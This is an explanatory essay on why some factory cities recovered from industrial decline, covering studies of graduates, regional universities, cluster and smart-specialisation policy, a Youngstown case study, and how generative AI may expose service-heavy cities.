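The index also doesn't measure how similar a city's industries are. A town that makes car seats can probably move into aircraft seats more easily than into software, because its workers and suppliers already know much of the job. Neffke, Henning and Boschma found that in 70 Swedish regions between 1969 and 2002, new manufacturing industries were more likely to appear where related ones already existed. Those unrelated to the rest of the local economy were more likely to disappear.

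The same shock often hits related industries together. If a steel town attracts a car-parts factory, both employers lose orders when car sales fall. A software firm would protect the city better in the long run, but it is harder to attract and would hire few steelworkers. A 50-year-old who has just lost a factory job needs a job in a related industry.

### How many factory cities recovered

*The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) followed 1,993 local labour markets in France, West Germany, Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States. It started from the decade when each country's factory employment peaked: 1970 in Britain and the United States, 1980 in France and Italy, and 1990 in Germany and Japan. Manufacturing hubs were the third of places with the highest share of jobs in manufacturing at the peak. A hub had recovered if its total employment grew at least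 as fast as the national average between the peak and 2010.

By that definition, 34 per cent of hubs recovered. The share was highest in Germany, at 47 per cent, and lowest in the United States, at 17 per cent. Among the fifth of American cities that depended most on factories, only 6 per cent recovered.

If factories had made no difference, perhaps slightly under half of the hubs would have beaten the average. Germany's share of 47 per cent therefore suggests that its factory cities were at almost no disadvantage, while America's share suggests a severe one. Some of the gap may come from timing, because factory cities fell further behind over time, and the German figures cover only two decades after the peak while the American ones cover four. But Japan's figures also cover two decades, and its share was close to the six-country average.

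Cities that began with similar shares of factory work ended up far apart.

| City | Factory share of jobs at the national peak | Job growth per decade, relative to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus, US | 35% | +1 point |
| Toledo, US | 39% | −13 points |
| Slough, Britain | 44% | +8 points |
| Middlesbrough, Britain | 44% | −17 points |
| Erlangen, Germany | 47% | +7 points |
| Wuppertal, Germany | 46% | −14 points |

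Gagliardi and colleagues point out that Columbus has Ohio State University. Columbus is also the state capital. Slough has no old university, but it is next to Heathrow airport and a short train ride from London. Examples like these are useful illustrations, but they can't show which advantage mattered.

Recovery here also refers to the number of jobs in the city, regardless of who holds them. Autor and colleagues found that places hit by the surge of Chinese imports could regain jobs while the people who lost the old ones stayed out of work.

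### Whether graduates made the difference

Cities with many graduates grew no faster than cities with few before factory employment peaked, but steadily pulled ahead afterwards. Gagliardi and colleagues compared places in the same country with the same share of factory jobs and found that one more graduate per 100 workers at the peak went with about one percentage point more job growth per decade.

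Graduates may have moved to cities with good prospects. To address this, the economists used the driving distance to the nearest college or university that already existed 20 years before the peak. Places near an old college had more graduates, and people who founded a college by 1950 are unlikely to have chosen its site because of what would happen to local factories after 1970. This method gave a larger effect, between 1.3 and 3 percentage points per decade, depending on which other characteristics they adjusted for.

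The average city had only about 4 graduates per 100 workers at the peak, so one more per 100 was a substantial difference. If employment in a factory city with 4 per cent graduates stayed flat for 40 years, the simple comparison implies that a factory city with 6 per cent would end up with about 8 per cent more jobs. The highest estimate implies about 26 per cent more.

In the British and American data, manufacturing employment fell at least as fast in well-educated cities as in less educated ones, and the new jobs came partly from services such as finance, research and education. The lack of graduates in American factory cities may also help explain why so few of them recovered. The economists calculated that if every city had started with its country's average share of graduates, about 30 per cent of American hubs would have recovered instead of 17 per cent.

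A newer OECD study also links recovery to higher education. *Resilient, bouncing back or trapped?*, by Ahrend and others (2026), covers 449 urban labour markets in Finland, France, Spain, Sweden, Britain and the United States from 1975 to 2023. It measures pressure on a place by counting the workers who leave declining industries, giving extra weight to losses concentrated in a few industries. A town that loses 2,000 jobs in steel scores higher than one that loses 200 in each of ten industries.

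According to Barreto and colleagues' summary, more than half of the places held up or recovered within a decade. But three-quarters saw employment or productivity fall, so at least a quarter of the places must be in both groups, for example by losing jobs and then regaining them. Places with more higher education, a broader range of services and a younger population coped better.

These findings are mostly correlations. Young people and service firms go to places that are already doing well, and a university town may have had better transport or a richer region around it for a century. Even distance to an old college could reflect another trait that became more valuable after 1970, such as pleasant surroundings.

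### Teacher-training colleges and asylums

American state governments unintentionally set up a better test between 1830 and 1930, when they built "normal schools", which trained teachers, and asylums for the mentally ill. Politicians used much the same criteria to choose sites for both: good access to a population centre, enough land and attractive scenery. Towns competed for both kinds of institution. When Kankakee, Illinois, won an asylum in 1877, residents celebrated with a bonfire and a band.

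In the early 20th century, normal schools and asylums were about the same size relative to their counties. Most of the normal schools then grew into public regional universities, such as Northern Illinois University, while the asylums stayed small. By 1970, enrolment at the former normal schools averaged well over 10 per cent of the county's population.

Howard, Weinstein and Yang (2022), in *Do Universities Improve Local Economic Resilience?*, compared 204 counties that got a normal school with 126 that got only an asylum. The two groups had looked much alike in 1840 and again in 1920. In simplified form, the economists estimated

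$g_i = \beta_1 C_i + \beta_2 M_i + \beta_3 (C_i \times M_i)$

where $g_i$ is job growth in county $i$, $M_i$ is manufacturing's share of its jobs at the start, and $C_i$ is 1 if the county got a normal school and 0 if it didn't. Each extra point of manufacturing changes growth by $\beta_2$ in an asylum county and by $\beta_2 + \beta_3$ in a college county. The table shows what ten extra points did.

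| | Rust Belt states, 1978–2018 | Whole country, 2000–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Job growth in asylum counties | −24 points | −12 points |
| Amount the college offset | +20 points | +10 points |
| Job growth in college counties | −4 points | −2 points |

So if an asylum county with 20 per cent of its jobs in factories grew by 40 per cent over the four decades, one with 30 per cent would have grown by only 16 per cent. The gap between two college counties with the same shares would have been about 4 percentage points. Factory jobs declined by similar amounts in both groups, but the college counties made up the difference in other industries.

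The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Given the published margins of error, the college could have offset anywhere from 5 to 34 points in the Rust Belt, and from almost none to about 20 in the later period. When the economists simply split the counties into those with more and less manufacturing, the pattern was similar but could have been due to chance. Still, the comparison deals with the choice of location far better than most studies of universities do, and it concerns ordinary teaching universities, which a small city is much more likely to have than one like Carnegie Mellon.

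### Why a university helped

Part of the explanation is that the university kept spending. When factories closed, enrolment and state funding held up, so the university kept paying its staff, who kept shopping locally. Howard and colleagues found that the university's own spending accounted for about 15 per cent of the county's extra resilience. If each dollar led to another dollar of local income, the figure would be 30 per cent, and including construction on campus would raise it above 40 per cent.

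The other likely explanation is education. In 1980, graduates made up an average of 15 per cent of the population in asylum counties and about two percentage points more in college counties. The difference was small for such large universities because most students left after graduating. Howard and colleagues could estimate the importance of education only from correlations, which suggest that it explains roughly a third of the resilience in the Rust Belt and a tenth in the later period. But they also cite a study by Feyrer, Sacerdote and Stern, which found that Rust Belt counties with more graduates were no more resilient.

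A city close to an old college often has the college's payroll as well as its graduates, and driving distance can't separate their effects. If the payroll contributed to the city's recovery, the higher estimates by Gagliardi and colleagues overstate the effect of graduates.

The explanations lead to different policies. If graduates attract employers, a city without a university could still try to keep or recruit them. If the benefit comes from steady public spending, scholarships for students who then move away would do little. Howard and colleagues found no sign that counties with more government jobs in general were more resilient. Universities seem to have helped because they grew, which prisons and county offices usually don't do in a slump.

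Very few small cities will get a new university, as states have been more inclined to merge campuses. The study compares having a large campus with not having one, so it can't show what adding 500 student places would do. It is more useful to a city whose state wants to close its existing campus. The state as a whole may gain less than the city from keeping that campus open, since the money would have supported jobs wherever the university was.

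### Deliberate attempts to build industries

Cluster programmes support related firms in one area, usually by paying for joint research, shared facilities or staff who put firms in touch with each other and with universities. Falck, Heblich and Kipar found that a programme in Bavaria made firms in the chosen industries about five percentage points more likely to innovate, even though they spent less on research. Martin, Mayer and Mayneris found that a French scheme for local groups of firms mostly supported firms that were falling behind and didn't reverse their decline in productivity.

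Neither result helps a city much in predicting how many residents will have jobs, because a firm can bring out a new product without hiring anyone. Cluster programmes also tend to make a city more specialised in its existing industry, which makes it more productive in good times but more exposed if that industry fails.

The European Union's smart specialisation policy is meant to avoid this by encouraging regions to move into new activities close to their existing strengths. Since 2014, a region has needed a smart specialisation strategy to get EU regional money for research and innovation. The region is supposed to consult firms and universities, then choose a few priorities. A region with a declining car industry might choose sensors or medical devices. The OECD's *Boosting innovation-led growth in regions in industrial transition* makes a similar case for starting from existing capabilities,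 but adds that governments should look at whether anyone will buy the results.

In practice, many regions avoided choosing. Di Cataldo, Monastiriotis and Rodríguez-Pose found that strategies often listed many priorities, which were only loosely connected to the region's own economy and tended to resemble those of its neighbours. Long lists are understandable, since employers in any industry left off will complain. But they make the policy hard to evaluate, because a region that names ten priorities may spend its money much as it would have anyway. The research by Becker and colleagues on EU grants and growth can't show whether the policy worked, because it ends in 2013.

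Diversifying is also riskier for small cities. A large region can back four industries and survive if three of them fail, but a city of 100,000 may have the staff and money to back only one. Its plan to diversify would then depend on that industry succeeding.

### Youngstown after steel

Youngstown is in the Mahoning Valley, roughly halfway between Cleveland and Pittsburgh. Its metropolitan area has more than 400,000 people, too many to count as a small city here, but it depended on one industry as heavily as many small cities do. In September 1977, Youngstown Sheet and Tube closed most of its mill in neighbouring Campbell and laid off about 5,000 people. Other steelmakers soon followed, and the closures eventually eliminated more than 40,000 jobs in the area, according to The Architectural League's *Mahoning Valley, Ohio*.

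The mills were old, and their owners had failed to modernise them. Sheet and Tube had belonged to a New Orleans company since 1969, and The Architectural League argues that distant managers felt little responsibility for the town. In *Youngstown still reeling from effects of Black Monday*, a 2017 article in the local newspaper, The Vindicator, one man recalled that the steelworkers' skills didn't transfer and that most never found jobs as good. "All our kids left," he said. The city's population fell from about 140,000 in 1970 to about 60,000 in 2020.

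*Why AI Could Create More Places Like Youngstown, Ohio* (Jick and Usher, 2026) calls Youngstown a symbol of what happens when America "stands idly by". That is fair in that Washington did little to cushion the closures, but local officials tried most of the available policies, mainly after the damage was done.

Youngstown gave companies millions of dollars in property tax breaks in return for promises of jobs. *These Companies Got Millions in Tax Breaks to Bring Jobs to Youngstown*, an investigation by The Business Journal and ProPublica, found that the deals had largely failed to produce them. A desperate city has little bargaining power and may find it hard to recover the money from a firm that is already struggling.

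The Youngstown Business Incubator, which gives start-ups space and advice, has a better reputation. It grew from two and a half floors of one building in 2001 to more than 120,000 square feet in four buildings by 2014 (Ideastream Public Media, 2014). Its biggest success by then was Turning Technologies, which makes audience voting systems for meetings and quiz shows. The Economic Development Administration calls the incubator one of the most successful in the country and credits it with reviving the city centre. But floor space and awards don't show how many jobs the incubator added, and some of its firms might have started elsewhere in the valley without it.

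A second incubator, for energy companies, followed in nearby Warren in 2010, according to The Business Journal's *Embracing an Emerging Technology Culture*. Two years later, the federal government chose Youngstown for America Makes, a $70 million 3D printing research institute. This is close to what advocates of diversifying into related industries recommend, since 3D printing can draw on a region's knowledge of metalworking. But the institute was very small compared with the job losses. Even at $67,000 per extra job, Bartik's estimate for business advice and customised training, $70 million would pay for about 1,000 jobs, and replacing 40,000 would cost $2.7 billion.

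Meanwhile the valley still relied on a large car plant that General Motors had opened in Lordstown in the 1960s. The plant closed in March 2019, after 53 years. "It felt exactly like Black Monday," a former mill worker told the university's student newspaper. Later, more than 40 years after the first mill closed, federal officials held an online summit on diversifying the region's economy, as the Economic Development Administration's *Youngstown Region Successfully Executes First Virtual REDS* describes.

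Youngstown also has a public university, so having one does not guarantee recovery. Youngstown State was fairly small, with about half as many students per resident as the typical college county in the study by Howard and colleagues. The loss of 40,000 jobs may also be too large for any university payroll to offset. Pittsburgh, about an hour's drive away, lost its steel industry and a third of its population too, then attracted work in robotics and medicine. But it had two major research universities and was several times larger, so its recovery is a poor guide for a city like Youngstown.

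Youngstown might have done even worse without the incubators and the institute, though nobody can know. Its history shows that an employer can leave much faster than a city can diversify.

### Whether universities and office work still protect a city

A well-educated city looked fairly safe when the main threat was machines that did routine work. Brookings' *Countering the geographical impacts of automation* described education as a defence, partly because complex work with other people was hard to automate and partly because educated workers adapt more easily. Generative AI has weakened the first reason. Barreto and colleagues report that regions with a lot of work in computing, finance and education tend to be the most exposed to generative AI. Those fields include many of the services that replaced factory jobs in the cities that recovered.

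The history of graduates also shows that a city's advantages may not be permanent. Having more graduates made no difference to a city's growth while factories were expanding, and became valuable only when the economy moved towards work that needed them. If AI shifts the economy again, towards care or construction for example, the cities that do best may be ones with a low share of graduates today. But firms that use AI may want more educated staff to direct it, in which case the advantage of having graduates would grow.

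Automation could hurt universities themselves. Howard and colleagues studied factory closures, mining declines and recessions, none of which hurt universities directly, and they state that their results don't cover shocks that do. In an ordinary slump, people who can't find work go back to college. They might do the same if AI eliminated office jobs, and a regional university would then support its city as it did before. But if school leavers decided that a degree no longer led to a job, enrolment would fall at the same time as local employment. Many universities would have little money to spare. The OECD's *Why does the financial sustainability of higher education matter?* describes university finances as an increasingly difficult problem across member countries.

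Moving into related industries is less useful here too, because AI can also do much of the work in the jobs most similar to a claims clerk's.

A city can therefore look diversified by industry and still be vulnerable. If a state capital's main employers are an insurer, a university and the state government, its Krugman index might be unremarkable, yet a large share of the staff at all three could be processing forms. Calculating the index from occupations instead of industries would reveal the problem, and most statistical agencies already publish the data needed. A new hospital would add nurses and porters, but it would also add more clerks in its billing department.
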